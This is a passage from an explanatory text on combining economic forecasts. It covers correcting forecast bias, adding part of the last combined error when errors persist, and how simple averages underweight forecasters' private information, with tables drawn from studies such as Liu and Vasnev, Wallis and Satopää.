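| Linear trend | 263.3 | 211.9 | 73.9 |
| Exponential trend | 84.4 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| Simple average | 110 | 120 | 57 |
| Best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight | 78.8 | 72.6 | 56 |

The corrected exponential trend, at 77.0, beats the best fixed-weight combination of the original forecasts, at 78.8. The difference is small for a sample of 16 errors, but the combination had an advantage in this comparison, because its weight depends on errors up to 1965 and the bias correction does not.

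Correcting the biases makes the simple average worse. The original forecasts had average errors of 2.1 and −1.1, which partly offset each other. The correction removes most of the exponential trend's bias but little of the bias in the linear trend, whose large errors came late and were slow to show up in the average of past errors. The best weight on the linear forecast also changes sign, from 0.16 to −0.22. The positive weight had helped mainly by offsetting the exponential trend's overprediction.

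After differencing, the two forecasts are close enough in accuracy for the simple average to do well again. Its sum is slightly lower than that of either forecast, and the best weights improve on it by only about 2%. Repairing the forecasts improved accuracy much more than any choice of weights could have.

Averaging forecasts instead of fixing them is harder to justify when their bias can be corrected. Hendry and Clements point out that researchers usually compare a combination only with the uncorrected forecasts, so some of the published gains from combining may come from biases that offset each other. Granger recommended removing bias from the individual forecasts before combining them. However, correcting a forecast by adding the average of its T past errors raises the error variance by a fraction 1/T. The correction is worthwhile on average if the true bias is larger than the error standard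 deviation divided by √T, or about 0.22 standard deviations with 20 periods.

### When errors persist from one period to the next

Persistent errors reduce the amount of information in a record. The estimated weight depends on the products of u, the combined error under the best weight, and d, the difference between the two forecasters' errors. Suppose that u has a correlation of a with its own previous value, that d has a correlation of b with its previous value, that both correlations fade geometrically, and that u and d are independent of each other. The cost of estimating the weight is then about

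(V*/T) × (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

If a and b are both 0.5, the variance added by estimating the weights rises by two-thirds, and the break-even record in the example goes from about 40 periods to about 66. If both are 0.8, the added variance is more than four times as high. It doesn't change if only one of them is nonzero. Persistence in both therefore strengthens the case for the simple average over estimated weights.

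Persistence also makes the next combined error partly predictable, but changing the weights does not use this predictability directly. Diebold pointed this out in *Serial Correlation and the Combination of Forecasts* (1988). According to Liu and Vasnev, he showed that errors of combined forecasts are often correlated over time, and considered general time-series models for them. Few later researchers pursued the idea.

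The simplest remedy is the one that Liu and Vasnev applied to the 1953 airline data, which adds half of the last combined error to the next combined forecast. If successive combined errors have a correlation of φ, this multiplies the MSE by

1.25 − φ

It therefore helps when φ is above 0.25 and does harm below that. For the airline errors, the formula implies a reduction of 29%, close to the actual 31%.

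The same correction helps with the output index, where the linear trend's persistent underprediction causes much of the error. For 1958–65, adding half of the last error reduces the sum of squared errors from 214 to 88 for the fixed covariance-based weights, from 122 to 56 for the fixed inverse-MSE weights and from 89 to 45 for the simple average. The corrected simple average does better than the best fixed weight chosen in hindsight, which had a sum of 50. The exponential trend alone still does best, with its sum falling from 52 to 30 after the same correction. Liu and Vasnev suggest half as a starting point, and it was not tuned to this index.

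They also tested the correction on unemployment forecasts by six members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They used forecasts from 2000 to 2019 and began the evaluation in 2006, after an initial period to estimate the weights. The table shows MSEs relative to the uncorrected simple average.

| Combination | Uncorrected | With half of the last error added |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.00 | 0.51 |
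| Estimated optimal weights | 1.03 | 0.59 |

With the correction, the estimated optimal weights went from slightly worse than the uncorrected simple average to 41% better. Estimating the weights and the size of the correction together did better still, with a relative MSE of 0.53. But the corrected simple average beat both, so the improvement is not a reason to prefer the optimal weights. The correction can remove much of the error that the methods share, but the combiner still has to estimate the weights.

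The practical gain is smaller than the table suggests because of the survey's timetable. When forecasters predict the next quarter, they do not yet know the outcome for the current one, so they cannot use the last error. Liu and Vasnev tried two substitutes on the survey's mean forecast of unemployment from 1969 to 2025, leaving out 2020–22. Adding half of the true last error to the forecast reduced the MSE by about 26%. When they replaced the missing outcome with the survey's own estimate for the current quarter, the MSE fell by about 10%. When they used the latest error that forecasters could have known, even the best correction reduced it by only about 2%. For GDP, neither substitute gave a meaningful gain.

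The correction can also do harm after a sudden shock or a change in persistence. When Liu and Vasnev included the pandemic years, adding half of the last unemployment error raised the MSE by about 35%, because it carried huge errors into the following quarter. In a simulation where the persistence of both forecasters' errors fell sharply halfway through, the correction raised the MSE in the second half by 11%. Estimating the correction's size from the whole past record raised it by 21%, because the old errors kept the estimate large.

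Anyone using the method should therefore first calculate φ between errors as far apart as the forecast horizon and publication delays require. Liu and Vasnev found that the method's benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead.

### When forecasters have private information

In *Combining Forecasts – Twenty Years Later* (1989), Granger identified a loss that better weights cannot remove. Suppose every forecaster has some public information and some private information that the others lack, and uses both correctly. Averaging N forecasts keeps the public part in full because every forecast contains it, but each private part appears in only one forecast, so it gets only 1/N of its proper weight.

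Wallis calculates the size of the loss in a slightly different version of the model. Two forecasters share a public estimate of the outcome, and each also has a private estimate. All three estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent with a variance of 1. Each forecaster averages the public estimate with their private one, which gives each forecast an MSE of 0.5.

The simple average of the two forecasts then puts a weight of 1/2 on the public estimate and 1/4 on each private one, and its MSE is 0.375. The best forecast would put 1/3 on each of the three estimates, for an MSE of 0.333. Covariance-based weights cannot improve on the simple average, because the two forecasters are equally accurate, so the optimal weights that sum to one are already 1/2 each.

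The loss grows quickly as forecasters join, if each brings separate information. These figures follow from Wallis's formulas, again with a variance of 1 for every estimate:

| Forecasters | MSE of the simple average | MSE of the best forecast | Multiplier on the average's distance from the public forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.167 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 1.82 |

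With ten forecasters, the simple average has three times the MSE of the best forecast, but it is still perfect by the variance argument's standard because equal weights are optimal.

The last column shows how to recover the best forecast if the public forecast is available separately. With two forecasters, the best forecast is 4/3 of their simple average minus 1/3 of the public forecast. If the public forecast of growth is 2% and the two forecasters average 2.6%, the best forecast is 2.8%. The average is too close to 2% because each forecaster could adjust the public forecast using only their own private information.

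These weights, 4/3 and −1/3, still sum to one. The problem in this model is that the public forecast is not among the forecasts being combined. Without it, dropping the sum-to-one rule is sometimes the best available response. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, studies calibrated forecasters, meaning that the outcome averages 3% over the occasions when they predict 3%. He proves that no weighted average with fixed, non-negative weights summing to one uses all the information in such forecasts, unless the forecasts given nonzero weight are all identical.

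In one of his examples, each of two forecasts is the sum of a shared part and a private part, measured from the outcome's long-run average. If the three parts are independent and each have a variance of 1, the formula gives each forecast a weight of 2/3, for a total of 4/3. The avoidable MSE falls from 0.50 with the simple average to 0.33. The shared part is intentionally overweighted so that the private parts count more fully.

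Neither result supports larger weights for every group. Both assume that forecasters interpret their information correctly. A forecaster who overreacts to private news already gives it too much weight, and averaging helps by reducing the overreaction. Satopää also explains that averaging can work well when forecasters rely on nearly the same information. His example is a 1906 country fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox they could all see. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. But in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, the average probabilities for political events were too cautious, and moving them away from 50% improved their accuracy.

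Economic surveys may have the same problem. Wallis describes a 2010 study in which Crowe examined the average growth forecasts that Consensus Economics publishes for 38 countries. Crowe found that the averages overweighted public information, including previously published averages. An adjustment based on the latest revision to the average, estimated on data up to 2006, would have reduced the root mean squared error for 2007 and 2008 by about 5%. Two years is a short test period, especially since it included the start of a worldwide recession.

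Private information weakens the case for using the simple average unadjusted without strengthening the case for covariance-based weights. A combiner who has a credible public forecast, such as last month's published consensus, can test whether the average makes too little use of private information by regressing the outcome minus the public forecast on the simple average minus the public forecast. A slope clearly above 1 suggests that it does. Only one slope has to be estimated however many forecasters there are, so estimation error reduces accuracy about as much as it does when estimating the weight for two forecasts.
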